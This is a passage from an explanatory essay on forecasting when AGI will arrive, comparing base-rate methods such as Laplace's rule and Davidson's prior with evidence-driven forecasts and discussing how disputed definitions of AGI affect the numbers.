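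Some mathematicians doubt that all these results mean much. Andrew Blumberg told reporters in July that the Jacobian counterexample was "exactly the kind of thing" he would expect from AI, since a machine can search through many more polynomials than a person. If he is right, the chance may have risen mainly for conjectures that a single example can refute. The Riemann result in November counts against that reading because it is a proof, which no search for an example could have supplied.

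A higher rate of solutions could make Sempere's test misleading in two opposite ways. Suppose the rate rose fivefold at the start of 2026, an invented figure. If Laplace's rule had been about right until then, mathematicians and AI systems would settle about 40 of the 206 within five years, far above the predicted range, and the rule would appear to fail. If AI Impacts' lower rate had been right until then, they would settle about 15, which is inside the range. The rule would then appear to pass, even though its predicted rate was too high for the first three years and too low for the last two. The unfinished test on the 2015 list would avoid this problem if it stopped before 2026.

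A forecaster might discard the older failures and count only from the start of 2025. Each conjecture still open at the end of 2026 then has only two failed years on record. Laplace's rule gives it a 25% chance of being solved in 2027 with yearly steps and a 32% chance with monthly steps, so the choice of step matters again. Neither figure is believable for a typical open problem. She would do better to start from the share of problems that AI systems solved in 2026, out of all those people gave them.

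A forecaster who counts calendar years treats 2026 as one more year without AGI. That lowers her forecast for the following decade from 12.5% to 12.3%, regardless of what AI systems did that year.

### Forecasts that use evidence of progress

Davidson deliberately ignored such evidence. He asked what someone would reasonably believe in 2021 if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only an annual report on the amount of research and computing power and the fact that AGI had not arrived. She would not know what any AI system could do, how close researchers were to AGI, or what they planned to try next. He meant the resulting forecast as a starting point to update with other evidence, which could raise or lower it.

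Forecasters who look at what AI systems can do now give much higher figures. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Its main evidence comes from METR, a research group that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. According to the post, that length is growing exponentially and would reach human level near the early end of those dates.

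The post also considers what might break the trend. AI that improves AI research could speed it up, and the author calls this one of the biggest blank spots in the forecast. The trend could slow if computing power runs short around 2028 or if AI can't keep learning on the job. The base-rate view plays a small part in the forecast, as one of the reasons for leaving a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045.

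Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects rapid change sooner. His forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after, or 76% by January 2037. Transformative AI here roughly means AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, or that has doubled the pace of technological progress. The two forecasts are not independent, because the blog post mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, though it prefers the later dates of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland.

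| Forecast | What has to arrive | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 1/300 prior, calendar years | AI that does virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost | 2.6% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly steps | The same | 12.3% |
| *My AI Opinions* | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | About 55% (interpolated) |
| Kokotajlo | Transformative AI | 76% |

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs is easier than doing virtually every cognitive task, and the blog post does not require AI to be as cheap as a person. The base rates are also conditional on 2026 ending without AGI, and applying the same condition to the other two forecasts would lower them slightly.

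The rest has to come from the evidence, and Bayes' theorem shows how strong that evidence would need to be. To move a forecaster from the 12.3% given by Laplace's rule to 55%, the AI progress she has seen must be about nine times as probable if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. If she starts from the 2.6% given by Davidson's prior, it must be about 45 times as probable. A forecaster who thinks the METR trend and the 2026 proofs are evidence that strong can accept both Davidson's prior and a forecast above 50%. If she thinks they are only five times as probable, she would reach 41% from Laplace's rule but 12% from Davidson's prior.

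Changing the time step can't raise the rule's forecast to 55%, since even the shortest step gives only 12.5%. To get 55% from the rule, she would have to start counting failures in about 2018.

### If people disagree about whether AGI has arrived

The Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement long before anyone proved it, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Even so, the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for a solution. Its president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AGI has no exact definition, and people have argued for years about whether it is already here. *My AI Opinions* says that AI is in one sense already smart enough for most knowledge work, and attributes what it still can't do to confusion, invented facts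 and a poor grasp of its own situation.

A more exact definition of AGI helps only to a limited extent. Ord points out that if the test is whether AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecast depends on how hard the last 1% are. Some of those might stay with people only for legal or personal reasons.

The forecaster has to use the same definition of AGI for both the record and the forecast. If she decides that a system released in 2026 meets a looser definition, the count under that definition ends with a success, and there is no first arrival left to predict. Under Davidson's stricter definition, the same year may still count as a failure. If she counted 70 failures under the strict definition and then forecast the looser event, her estimate would be too low, because the looser event was more likely all along.

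If the count starts in 1956, leaving out the last three years, which are disputed, raises the forecast from Laplace's rule for the next 10 years only from 12.3% to 12.8%. If the count starts in 2020, the forecast rises from 59% to 71%, because those three years are half the record.

She may also be unsure whether AGI by her own definition already exists, for instance because nobody has tested the best systems on enough kinds of work. If she puts the chance that it does at 10%, her chance of AGI existing by the end of 2036 is 10% plus nine-tenths of her base-rate forecast. That comes to 21% with Laplace's rule and 12% with the 1/300 prior, where most of the total comes from the chance that AGI already exists.
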